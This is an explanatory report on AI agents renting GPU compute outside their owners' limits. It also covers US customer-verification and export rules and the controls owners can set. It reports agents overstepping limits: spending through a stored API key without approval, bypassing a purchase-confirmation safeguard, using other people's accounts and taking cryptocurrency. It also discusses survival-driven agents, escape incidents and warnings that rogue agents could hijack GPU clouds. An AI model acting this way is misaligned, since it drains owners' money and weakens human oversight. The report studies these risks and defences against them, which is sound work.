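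Some of this is exaggerated. The press release mentions minimum commitments at AWS and Google Cloud, but both rent machines on demand without one. RunPod and Lambda already spare small customers most of the delay, with or without an agent. Still, a new AWS customer with a GPU quota of zero has to request an increase and wait. A developer who needs a GPU for two hours could reasonably prefer to let an agent rent one elsewhere, and the agent may also be more reliable than a busy person at shutting the machine down afterwards.

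Sharma goes further and treats agents' dependence on people for infrastructure as a bottleneck that should disappear as agents become more capable. BlockEden.xyz agrees, calling agent designs that require a person's involvement in getting GPUs "a bug, not a feature."

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, objects to this direction. Christopher reports that Buterin was criticizing the Conway project, whose agents must earn enough money to pay for their own computing or stop running. Buterin objects that such agents "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". An agent that pays for its own computing can run longer before anyone checks what it has done, so its mistakes have more time to grow. Buterin wants Ethereum to provide guardrails for AI, including limits on how much money agents can use.

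Christopher shares some of this worry because Conway makes survival the agent's goal, and AI models have already gone to some lengths to avoid being turned off. The software developer Nader Dabit defended the project, arguing that people in cryptocurrency have often made progress by releasing something strange before anyone understood why it mattered. Christopher would like to see more such experiments, but in controlled settings.

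Dabit's argument supports trying the idea more than it supports releasing it to everyone. A failed cryptocurrency experiment mostly hurts its investors, but an agent that can pay for its own servers could cause trouble for people who never agreed to take part.

Buterin's objection applies less strongly to io.net, where an agent needs a key from someone's account and the machines stop when the credit runs out. If the owner keeps the wallet and adds $50 at a time, the agent will have to ask for more credit often. An agent given a wallet with $10,000 in it could run the $16-an-hour machine for nearly a month before asking for more money.

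## What agents have done: unapproved spending and use of other people's accounts

Under the providers' rules, an agent that reaches a hyperscaler's quota could rent GPUs elsewhere, but it is less clear whether any agent has done so. In the closest reported cases, agents ran up bills nobody had approved or used other people's accounts. None of those agents is reported to have rented GPUs to avoid a quota, though a small rental of that kind could easily go unreported.

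### A usage limit and two paid services

The case most like avoiding a quota comes from dev112, a developer who posts on OpenAI's forum. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026), dev112 describes splitting a large image and video analysis job across ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which includes limited use.

According to dev112, one session reached the limit and then wrote programs that sent the work to OpenAI's pay-per-use service, using a key stored in the project folder. The programs could also use Google's Gemini with a key from the same folder. Both companies charged for use that day, with OpenAI charging about $453 for 1,917 requests.

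The agent hadn't broken an explicit rule, because its instructions ruled out the ChatGPT website but didn't mention the pay-per-use service, which dev112 had never planned to use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had always asked dev112 before spending money, and dev112 assumed Codex would do the same.

A spending limit didn't help much either. dev112 had set a $600 monthly limit at OpenAI, but the July bill came to $812.47. Codex's own request log showed nothing unusual because separate programs had made the calls, so dev112 discovered the spending on the billing page.

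However, dev112's line numbers for excerpts from the session's transcript place the agent's programs at the beginning and the limit message at the very end, which casts doubt on this story. The agent may have hit the limit more than once, or it may have started using the paid services before it hit the limit. In the second case, it spent money without asking but wasn't getting around a limit.

The agent bought answers from models rather than GPU time. At $5 per GPU-hour, $453 would have paid for about 90 hours on one GPU. The agent might have rented a GPU just as readily if the job had needed one and the folder had contained a RunPod key.

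### The DN42 bill

In May 2026 another agent ran up a much larger bill without leaving AWS. Its operator, JertLinc, had asked it to index DN42, a network hobbyists use to practise using the technology behind the internet. JertLinc gave it full access to an AWS account and a deadline of the following week. Most of the details come from *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), a first-hand account by a member of the network.

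The agent decided it needed five AWS machines with 48 vCPUs each, plus equipment to spread traffic between them, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026). These were general-purpose machines without GPUs. The agent then applied its setup template repeatedly, which created duplicates. Members of the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

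About a day later, the operator noticed a card charge of $6,531.30. AWS then reduced the bill to $1,894. The original charge averaged $272 an hour. A limit of $80 an hour, like RunPod's, would have capped the day's charge at $1,920.

The agent didn't need another provider, because its AWS quota didn't stop it. Five of these machines use 240 vCPUs, so the account's quota for general-purpose machines was presumably at least 240. A quota of 64 would have limited the agent to one machine. A GPU quota of zero would have made no difference, because AWS counts GPU machines separately.

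The operator's account consists of a few messages. In one, the operator said they had stopped the agent because of "the cost too high and much charges on card". About an hour later, an email to the network's mailing list reported the bill and asked for cryptocurrency donations. The software vendor Waxell points out that outsiders can't verify these messages, so the case depends on what Lan Tian and the operator have said.

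The request for donations gives some reason for doubt. A DN42 member had already suspected a scam on the first day but couldn't see what anyone would gain from it. Still, someone with an unexpected $6,500 bill might well ask for help.

Members of the network also teased the agent and tried to trap it in time-wasting text, so its behaviour that day was partly a response to them.

### Purchases that nobody requested

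Christian Posta, a technology executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, according to *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026). Posta wasn't sure what else the agent had touched.

Smith doesn't identify the services or give their cost, so the story is little help in judging how easily an agent could rent GPUs. Solo.io also has a commercial reason to tell it, since the company released a free tool for monitoring agents on employees' laptops in September 2026 and is planning a product for businesses based on it. Still, Posta hadn't asked for anything that obviously required a cloud account, so an owner can't assume that only agents with computing-heavy jobs will look for one.

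An agent may also skip a confirmation step that its maker promised. In February 2025, a user asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, to compare grocery prices. It bought $31.43 worth of groceries instead. According to the AI Incident Database, Operator reportedly bypassed a safeguard requiring the user's confirmation, and OpenAI acknowledged the failure. io.net's customers rely on a similar safeguard when they trust an agent to ask before it buys credit.

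### When the account belongs to someone else

In all of these cases, the agent spent its owner's money. Someone who steals access to a customer's account can leave the customer with the bill. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers stole its access keys and ran up $14,000 in charges in one day by using Claude models through AWS. They didn't need to rent a machine, so a GPU quota wouldn't have stopped them.

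In July 2026, an OpenAI test agent that had broken into Hugging Face also used accounts at four other services without permission, according to Lacsina's *OpenAI says rogue AI agent accessed more services after Hugging Face incident*. One case involved a customer of the compute provider Modal. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, denied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the agent had compromised Modal's own platform.

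Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* reports that another OpenAI agent took cryptocurrency it didn't own to pay a fee, though the coins came from a test network and had no monetary value.

Neither agent depended on its owner's payment method. In such cases, setting a quota or spending limit on the owner's account or cancelling the owner's card doesn't stop the agent. Identity and card checks don't help much either, because the real customer has already passed them.

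An agent using another customer's account may still face that account's limits. At AWS, the customer's quota would apply, and at RunPod, the customer's prepaid balance would run out. But a large company's account might have room for hundreds of GPUs, and the company might not notice a few extra machines on its bill.

### Sutskever's warning about GPU clouds

An agent that took over a GPU cloud itself might not be bound by any customer's limits. Ilya Sutskever warned on 1 September 2026 that rogue agents will try this to run more copies of themselves, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*. He described GPU clouds' cybersecurity as limited, urged the providers to strengthen it substantially, and asked companies with strong security models to help.

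MindStudio adds that AI start-ups of many kinds have been moving into GPU rental, which brings less experienced companies into the business.

No GPU cloud appears to have answered Sutskever directly, but SemiAnalysis had published relevant test results two days earlier. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July. Some providers separated their customers so poorly that the testers could see information about other customers, including banks, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. In the worst case, one customer could run programs on another's machines, which the testers demonstrated using two of their own accounts.

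The testers reported every problem to the provider concerned, and either confirmed the fix themselves or received written confirmation of it. New problems can still appear, because many depend on how a company sets up and maintains its systems. The testers knew of only one GPU cloud, Together, that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws.

These results support Sutskever's claim about weak security more than the prediction about agents. The testers were people using AI models, and they had customer access from the start. An agent might get the same access by becoming a customer, but the tests don't show whether it would try to take over a provider or could stay there unnoticed.

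In August, Nanos and colleagues also doubted that AI had already transformed cybersecurity, because most of the statistics they checked showed no clear change. By the end of November they were much more alarmed. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) called the situation "the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity" and listed recent breaches at two AI infrastructure companies, Lightning AI and Fireworks AI. Human hackers also break into such companies, so the breaches alone aren't evidence that rogue agents are after GPUs.

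*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates the kinds of incident that have happened from those that haven't. Agents have broken into other people's systems and have broken out of their own restricted environments. In October, Sourbut still considered a full escape hypothetical, though perhaps near. Sutskever's scenario would probably count as a full escape, since the copies would run on machines that the agent's developer doesn't control.

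On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a more capable version of the group of agents behind the Hugging Face attack could take over computers across the internet within six to twelve months (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). If he is right, better security at GPU clouds would protect only some of the machines at risk. Amodei proposed slowing AI development and committed Anthropic to the first step of a three-part plan.

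### How much a few incidents can show

The number of incidents is uncertain. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major cases of agents escaping their restricted environments by 9 September. Five days later, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reported that details of many other instances had surfaced over the previous two weeks. The articles may define an incident differently, but the count clearly also depends on what companies have disclosed so far.

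Techdirt objects to the word "rogue" because it unhelpfully makes software sound human. The objection fits dev112's case fairly well, since the agent had a job to finish, a working key and no instruction against using it, which explains what it did without supposing that it had turned against its owner. An owner who wants to prevent a repeat would do better to remove the key than to monitor the agent for hostile intent.

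The incidents also aren't independent, because dev112's agent, the Hugging Face attack and the cryptocurrency incident all involved the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They may reflect that model, or OpenAI's training, more than agents in general. dev112 had a better experience with Claude Code, which hints that agents differ, though that is only one person's experience.

The cases also don't show how often agents spend without approval. An agent that reaches a limit and stops doesn't make the news, and dev112 described only one of the ten sessions. Large bills also attract more attention than small ones. An agent that rented a GPU for two hours on its owner's card would add about $10 to the statement, and the owner might never notice. The lack of a reported GPU rental is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Providers' records might help, but a provider often can't tell whether an agent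 or its owner started a machine.

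## United States rules on who may rent computing power

Better records of who rents each GPU would help investigators with incidents like these, but US law doesn't generally require providers to keep them. Sanctions law bars US companies from dealing with certain people and countries, which gives providers a reason to screen customers' names, but it doesn't require them to ask for an identity document. The checks covered so far, from CoreWeave's sales approval to Vast.ai's email code, seem to be mostly voluntary.

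In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. The proposal doesn't appear to have become law. A different rule took effect in November 2026, but it applies to far larger amounts of computing power than an agent is likely to rent with a card.

### The 2024 proposal to verify foreign customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, made the proposal in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It was aimed at US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which rent out basic resources such as processors and storage for customers to run their own software on. That describes the hyperscalers and almost certainly GPU clouds such as Lambda and RunPod.

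Each provider would have needed a Customer Identification Program, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared to those banks have long had. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, providers would have had to track every customer's identity but verify only the foreign ones. The rule would therefore have depended heavily on how providers tested customers' claims to be American.

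Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) adds that the checks extended to a customer's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Otherwise, a foreign buyer could have satisfied the provider with a shell company's documents.

The proposal also covered foreign resellers of US cloud services. This could have mattered for agents that rent DigitalOcean machines through a reseller and pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. A foreign reseller would have had to run its own identification programme, and DigitalOcean would have had to make sure it did.

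Providers would also have had to report certain cases in which foreign customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department would have been able to prohibit or restrict business with particular countries or people involved in malicious cyber activity.

The department took comments until 29 April 2024. If it had adopted the rule, providers would have had a year to set up their programmes, according to Mondaq (2024).

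The proposal rested on two presidential orders. One, from January 2021, concerned foreign hackers' use of US cloud services, and a White House notice from March 2025 still listed it among the measures against cyberattacks. The other was President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. The AI reporting duty therefore lost much of its legal basis, but the identity checks probably didn't, and the department might still be able to revive them.

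Even if the department had adopted the proposal, an agent with an American owner would have faced no new verification. The 2021 order was a response to foreign hackers, so the proposal left out domestic customers, who are just as likely as foreign ones to lose track of an agent.

### The rule in force since November 2026

Until November 2026, US export controls treated renting a chip differently from buying one. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing power wasn't subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a licence to import an advanced Nvidia chip could rent the same chip in a data centre in another country without one.

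The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public is still commenting on it. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

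The rule's test is where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any country. A data centre in Norway that rents GPUs to a Chinese company could need a licence, while one that rents only to Norwegian companies wouldn't under this part of the rule. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes new restrictions on data centres in the embargoed countries.

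The duty to check customers falls on several businesses:

- Chip exporters have to consider who will use the computing power. "Knowledge" in export law includes an awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape the duty by deliberately not asking.
- Data centres have to find out who their customers are and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, directly or indirectly.
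- If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, needs the licence.

Foreign chip factories have to check their customers too, but those customers design chips and don't rent them.

Data centres that already served these companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The Bureau decides each application on its merits. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop.

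The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the department considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. This part of the rule could make GPUs scarcer in those countries, but it doesn't require anyone to identify who rents them.

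Chips bought and installed inside the United States seem to fall outside the rule, because it applies to exports and transfers abroad. The Bureau's summary refers to "overseas data centers". A GPU cloud that runs only US data centres would therefore have no new duty to identify its customers, wherever they live.

An earlier rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, comes closer to an ordinary identity check. It lets companies apply for licences to send certain advanced chips to China. One condition is that the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This condition applies only to companies that receive chips under those licences, so it doesn't affect the GPU clouds and marketplaces covered here.

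### What 12 million TPP means in GPUs

The November rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s.

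The table applies the same calculation to three GPUs, using Nvidia's published speeds and RunPod's list prices.

| GPU | TPP per GPU | GPUs needed to pass the threshold | Approximate rent per hour | Eight GPUs as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 SXM | 4,992 | About 2,400 | $5,300 | 0.3% |
| H100 SXM | 15,832 | About 760 | $3,300 | 1.1% |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 330 | $2,700 | 2.4% |

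Eight H100s, which would cost about $35 an hour at RunPod, come to about 1 per cent of the threshold. A new RunPod account with the default spending limit of $80 an hour could rent 18 H100s, or 2.4 per cent of the threshold. Even the CoreWeave customer in the earlier example, with quotas totalling 320 H100s, would reach 42 per cent.

To pass the threshold with H100s, an agent would have to find 760 available GPUs during a shortage and spend about $2.4 million a month on them. At that rate, a card with $1,000 on it would last 18 minutes. The threshold applies only if the agent's owner is a company from one of the listed countries.

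The rule may still affect small rentals indirectly. The Bureau's text refers in some places to computing power for "an entity" and in others to "companies", so it is unclear whether a data centre should apply the threshold to each customer separately or to their combined computing power. If the combined total counts, 95 Chinese companies renting eight H100s each would put the data centre over the threshold. It would then need to know where even its small customers have their headquarters.

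According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a unified whole. A company therefore can't stay under the limit simply by splitting 1,000 H100s between two connected buildings. A marketplace's independent hosts look much less like a unified whole, because their machines mostly aren't connected to one another.

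TPP measures how fast chips can calculate, so the threshold is more like a quota than a spending limit. A company running 700 H100s continuously for a year would apparently stay below it, despite doing far more computation in total than one that ran 800 for a weekend.

The limit gets tighter with each generation of chips because speed has risen faster than price. By the table's figures, reaching the threshold costs about half as much per hour with B200s as with A100s. GPUs would still have to become much faster for eight of them to reach it.

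The government's view of what counts as a small amount has also changed. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau never enforced and has rescinded, had an exception for low amounts of computing power that didn't present significant security risks. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the exception went up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s. The new threshold is less than half as high, though the comparison is loose because the old exception covered shipments of chips.

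### The case for checking customers

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argue that compute providers should help governments oversee AI. They compare providers to airlines and banks, which verify customers' identities and keep records on them. An AI developer that rents chips might not report its work honestly, but the provider has a separate record of what the developer used.

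Providers already hold much of the information that such oversight would need. They know whom they bill and have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to estimate how much computing power a job has consumed and whether it is, for example, large-scale training or inference. It wouldn't reveal what data a customer trained on or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. To find that out, the provider would need the customer's code and data, or new technology that lets the customer prove such facts without revealing the rest.

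A customer can't easily falsify records of GPU hours, because the provider measures them on its own equipment. But a customer could hide the size of a large job by splitting it among several providers, each of which would see only its own part. The type of work is easier to disguise than the amount, and Heim and colleagues list detecting it despite attempts at evasion among the unsolved problems.

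Names are even weaker evidence because the customer supplies them. The provider can verify a document or a company's registration. This makes a fake identity harder to maintain but, like a card check, doesn't show who is using the account.

Records like these would be most useful after something had gone wrong. If a security team traced an attack to a rented GPU server, a provider with the customer's verified name could tell investigators which company to contact. If the provider had only an email address, investigators might end up writing to an inbox that an agent controls.

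### Cost, privacy and moving abroad

A fixed cost per customer is hardest on providers with many small customers. If each identity check cost $2, it would equal a fifth of the first payment from a RunPod customer who buys $10 of credit, but a negligible share of a CoreWeave contract worth millions. Some honest customers would also give up if asked for a passport. This would hurt providers that compete on quick sign-up, such as RunPod and Vast.ai, more than those that already use a sales team.

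Heim and colleagues avoid most of this cost by applying their measures only to customers running jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so they expect little effect on competition. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* similarly exempts customers below a set amount of computing power. Focusing on large customers makes sense if the concern is a company secretly training a dangerous model, but it does almost nothing about an agent paying by card. Even $10 million, the low end of that spending range, would buy 2 million GPU-hours at the earlier example price of $5 per hour.

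It is therefore hard to write a policy that covers agents and is also cheap. The 2024 proposal would have come closer to covering small rentals, because it would have required providers to verify foreign customers in general, but it would also have cost small providers more.

The privacy objection is stronger for GPU clouds than for banks. A provider that collects passports has to store them or the results of checking them, and in August 2026 Nanos and colleagues described security tests in which some providers' customers could see information about one another. A rule meant to make these companies safer could therefore put customers' identity documents at risk. Providers could leave the documents with a specialist, as Latitude.sh does with Stripe Identity, but attackers would then target the specialist.

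Heim and colleagues would protect privacy by collecting only high-level information, such as how much computing power a customer used. This works for measuring usage, but checking an individual's identity requires personal information, and customers who rent a single GPU for a weekend are often individuals.

Customers might also move to providers in countries with looser rules. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. The smallest renters seem most likely to move. A company training a large model can't easily leave because it needs thousands of connected GPUs, which few providers have available. An agent that wants eight GPUs can compare offers in several countries within minutes.

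This problem affects export controls less because they apply to the chip itself. The November rule covers certain US chips in any country, even after another company has built them into its own servers. The department also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. In principle, the government could require identity checks on all renters as a condition of exporting chips, much as the January 2026 rule does for China. But every foreign provider that uses American chips would have to bear the cost of these checks, and the requirement would be hard to enforce against thousands of people renting out a gaming PC.

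### When the customer is real but an agent is acting

The November rule's summary and statement of purpose concern companies that could use rented chips to train or run models for weapons development, spying or cyberattacks. They don't mention software agents. The 2024 proposal also dealt with foreign customers, and an agent can't be a customer because it isn't a legal person. In both cases, the customer would presumably be the account holder.

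One action Heim and colleagues suggest a provider might take is disabling an AI system that behaves uncontrollably, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. This would apply to software already running on the provider's machines, but it wouldn't help the provider notice that an applicant for an account is an AI agent.

If a German design company had opened an account with a US GPU cloud under the 2024 proposal, the provider would have verified the company and its owners. If the company's agent had later used the company's access key to start eight H100s, the agent wouldn't have needed to deceive anyone, because the check would already have been complete.

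The check could still help the company regain control. If the provider saw unusual use, it could contact a director whose details it had verified, and the director could ask the provider to stop the machines. This works only if the message reaches a person and the provider notices something unusual, which it may not when eight H100s run for a weekend.

An identity check would be a bigger obstacle to an agent trying to open a new account without its owner's help. How the provider checks identity matters more than whether the law requires it to. An agent that can read the owner's files might get past a request for a passport scan, but a request for live video of the passport holder would probably stop it, at least until convincing fakes are easy to make.

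Lawmakers could also require providers to check with the verified customer again when use rises sharply, as banks sometimes do with unusual payments. For the German company, a phone call before the eight GPUs started would be more useful than a second check of its registration papers. But an owner who rents GPUs every day would soon tire of the calls and might well ask the agent to answer them.

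## What an agent's owner can limit: credentials, payments and suppliers

An owner who doesn't want such calls can restrict the agent in advance. A quota applies to only one provider's cloud, so the owner needs limits that still hold when the agent goes to another provider. Existing software that switches providers automatically shows what an agent needs to switch.

### How SkyPilot tries one cloud after another

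SkyPilot is open-source software, first developed at the University of California, Berkeley, that runs a job on whichever cloud can supply the machines. The user states what the job needs, and SkyPilot tries the cheapest match first. According to SkyPilot's *Provisioning Compute*, if the user lacks quota or no machines are free, it tries the other regions of the same cloud, then the next cheapest cloud.

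In one of SkyPilot's examples, a user asks for eight A100s with a single command. Azure lists them at $27.20 an hour, Google Cloud at $29.39 and AWS at $32.77. Azure can't provide them, so SkyPilot tries Google Cloud, where the first zone has run out and the second has a machine. The user pays $2.19 an hour more than Azure's price.

*SkyPilot* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes software that temporarily blocks a location that has failed and then works out the best plan without it. If every location fails, the software can report an error or keep trying. Yang, Wu and colleagues needed three to five attempts to get eight V100s (older Nvidia GPUs) on AWS, depending on when they asked.

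SkyPilot can use only the clouds for which it has credentials. According to SkyPilot's *Installation*, it needs an API key for Lambda or RunPod, and an access file for CoreWeave from a cluster the customer has already created. An owner who supplies only AWS and Google Cloud credentials limits SkyPilot to those two clouds.

SkyPilot's `sky check` command lists the clouds whose credentials work. An owner could run it on the agent's computer to look for forgotten keys like the one that dev112's agent found in the project folder. It would miss keys stored in unusual places and keys for services that SkyPilot doesn't support.

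SkyPilot publishes a skill that lets an agent check which clouds are ready to use and guide the user through adding credentials for more. An owner who follows those steps to get a job running may not notice that they have approved a new supplier.

Limiting an agent's credentials would restrict it less if a single credential gave access to many clouds. Yang and colleagues expect commercial brokers to offer customers one account, pay each cloud on their behalf and bill them afterwards. An owner who gave an agent credentials for such a broker would approve its use of every cloud the broker offers.

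### Which jobs move easily

A packaged program that needs little data is the easiest job to move. SkyPilot gave Claude Code such a job, based on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project. The agent edits a short training script, runs it for five minutes on one GPU and keeps the changes that help. A short file lists the GPU type, the software to install and the command to run, so the same experiment can run on many clouds.

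Claude Code submitted about 910 experiments in eight hours on 16 GPUs, for under $300 including the cost of the model. The GPUs came from clusters that SkyPilot's team already had, so the agent didn't have to find or pay a supplier. The team had asked it to stick to 16 GPUs, and it did.

Large datasets cost more to move because cloud providers charge for data that leaves. Yang and colleagues moved 150 GB of images from AWS to Google Cloud in about three minutes for $13. Training on Google's own AI chips then cost $44, for a total of $57, compared with $85 for staying at AWS. When they made the dataset four times as large, SkyPilot left it on AWS. At the same rate, the transfer would have cost $52 and brought the total to $96.

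But that comparison assumes that AWS would run the job. An agent with a GPU quota of zero has to move the data or give up. Yang and colleagues estimate that moving a terabyte would take about 20 minutes and cost about $90, the price of 18 GPU-hours at $5 each. They also cite a Microsoft study in which most datasets for machine learning products were between 1 GB and 1 TB. Transfer charges probably won't stop an agent with a few hundred dollars, though the owner may notice them on the AWS bill.

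Connections to other systems are a bigger obstacle. A program that reads from a database on a company's private network won't work on an outside machine unless someone opens a connection. Some databases are managed, meaning the cloud company runs them for the customer. Other clouds have equivalents for those based on open-source software such as Postgres, but someone has to copy the data and point the program to the new database. If a program depends on a service that only one cloud offers, someone has to rewrite part of the program. A capable coding agent could do some of this work itself.

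An agent has few of these problems if it runs copies of an openly available model, because it can download the model and doesn't need the owner's data.

### Cards made for agents

A spending limit on a card applies across providers, because every purchase on the card counts towards the same total. Several companies now issue cards specifically for agents, and these cards differ in who can change the limit.

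Mercury provides financial accounts and cards to businesses. With Mercury's *Agent cards*, the owner sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and the agent can retrieve the card number by itself. Only a person using Mercury's website or app can create an agent card, change its limit or unfreeze it, and the owner can't turn off these protections. An agent can create ordinary virtual cards through Mercury's software, but it can't read their numbers.

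Privacy.com, which issues virtual cards, has a connector for Claude with far fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Privacy.com* lists tools for creating cards, restarting paused ones and changing their spending limits. An owner who set a $50 limit and then enabled all of these tools would be relying on Claude not to change the limit.

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* lets a business combine several limits on one card. Stripe's examples include a card limited to $1,000 a month and $100 per payment, and another that works only at airlines and hotels. An owner could use the second kind of limit to stop a travel-booking agent from using its card to pay a GPU cloud.

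Limiting payments by merchant type is less useful if the agent needs some computing services but not others. DigitalOcean sells both website hosting and GPU machines, so such a limit can't allow one and block the other.

Such rules can be blunt. Ramp, which provides company cards, blocks its agent cards at merchants in the category "Computer Network / Information Services", along with betting, dating and pharmacies, according to its *Limits & restrictions*. That may exclude some GPU clouds, but a merchant's category depends on how its payment company has classified it, so an owner would have to check each provider.

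Ramp also creates a new card number for each purchase. According to Ramp, the number works at one merchant, up to the amount requested, and expires after the first authorisation or after 12 hours. An agent could buy $50 of RunPod credit with it but couldn't use it for automatic top-ups, because Ramp's agent cards don't support later charges to a saved card. They don't support 3-D Secure either, so Genesis Cloud would presumably refuse them.

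The agent chooses the merchant, though, so the owner's protection comes from the rules on the fund that pays for the purchase. Ramp's *Payments* says these can include a spending limit, merchant rules and approvals. If the rules allow RunPod, a card number that works only at RunPod doesn't restrict the agent much.

Spending can also slightly exceed a card's limit. Stripe warns that a merchant may collect more than it first asked the card to approve, and gives an example in which $75 became $92. The owner can dispute the difference within 110 days.

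### A $200 monthly cap at three providers

Suppose an owner gives an agent a credit card capped at $200 a month, and the agent opens new accounts at RunPod, Latitude.sh and Lambda. Suppose also that all three accept the card and that a GPU costs $5 an hour. Each row of the table shows what would happen if the agent used only that provider.

| Provider | Provider's own limit | What stops the agent | GPU time before then |
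|---|---|---|---|
| RunPod | $80 an hour | The card, after $200 | 40 GPU-hours |
| Latitude.sh | $100, over an unspecified period | The provider, after $100 | 20 GPU-hours |
| Lambda | None published | Perhaps nothing until the weekly invoice | 1,344 GPU-hours on one eight-GPU machine |

At RunPod, the card's limit is much tighter than the provider's, because the agent has to pay in advance and the card allows only $200. At Latitude.sh, the agent reaches the provider's limit first. Prepaying $100 to each would use up the card, and adding more prepaid providers wouldn't increase the total the agent could spend.

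Lambda bills after use, so the card would decline the $6,720 charge for the week, but the owner would still owe the money.

A card cap limits payments but does not prevent further debt. An owner who wants to lose no more than $200 could restrict the card to providers that take payment in advance and that stop the machines when the money runs out, though this would exclude Lambda even for approved work.

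If a $200 monthly cap resets on the first, an agent could spend $200 on the last day of one month and another $200 the next morning. A daily limit of $20 would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from running one eight-GPU machine for even an hour.

### Wallet limits and approval above a threshold

A cryptocurrency wallet can have similar limits, such as $5 per payment or $20 a day. These limits matter most for x402 purchases, where the agent may be able to pay a seller without opening an account.

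If only the agent's own payment software checks a spending limit, an agent that holds the wallet's key could bypass the limit by using other software. The limit is much firmer if the wallet company enforces it on its own servers, or if it is part of the blockchain program that holds the money. The simplest protection is to keep only a small balance in the wallet.

A limit on each payment does little without a daily limit. io.net sells credit in amounts from $1, so an agent limited to $5 per payment could still make several purchases to reach the $16 it needs for the first hour of a four-GPU machine. A $20 daily limit would let it run that machine for an hour and a quarter a day.

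Owners can also require approval for payments above a set amount. Stripe can send the merchant and amount of each card payment to the owner's software, which then approves or declines it. By default, the software has two seconds to respond, which is too short for a person to decide. It would have to decline a large payment, ask the owner and let the agent try again later. If the software doesn't respond in time, Stripe applies the card's default rules, so those need to be strict too.

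A per-payment threshold of $50 wouldn't catch eight RunPod top-ups of $25, which total $200. Stripe suggests also checking for an unusual number of payments in a short time. The owner could also set a monthly cap to limit the loss if a few small payments are missed.

### Approved suppliers, network rules and central purchasing

An owner can also limit which companies the agent deals with. SkyPilot's *Advanced Configuration* describes a setting that lists the allowed clouds. SkyPilot disables any cloud not on the list the next time it checks credentials.

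On a single computer, this setting is in a file in the user's home folder, where an agent with ordinary access could edit it. A company can instead run SkyPilot on a shared server and give the agent only a login, so that the cloud credentials can stay on the server, out of the agent's reach. The owner should also check the agent's role there, because SkyPilot's sample configuration makes users administrators by default.

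A shared server can apply more detailed rules. SkyPilot lets administrators write short programs that inspect every request and can change or reject it. One of its example programs rejects requests to start machines that don't have an automatic shutdown time.

An owner could use the same feature to set a quota across every cloud the agent can reach through SkyPilot, by refusing any request that would bring the agent above eight GPUs in total. The program would first have to count the machines already running, and according to SkyPilot, looking up their status adds a few seconds to each request.

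None of these rules cover purchases made outside SkyPilot. An agent with its own RunPod key can start a machine directly, without sending the request through SkyPilot.

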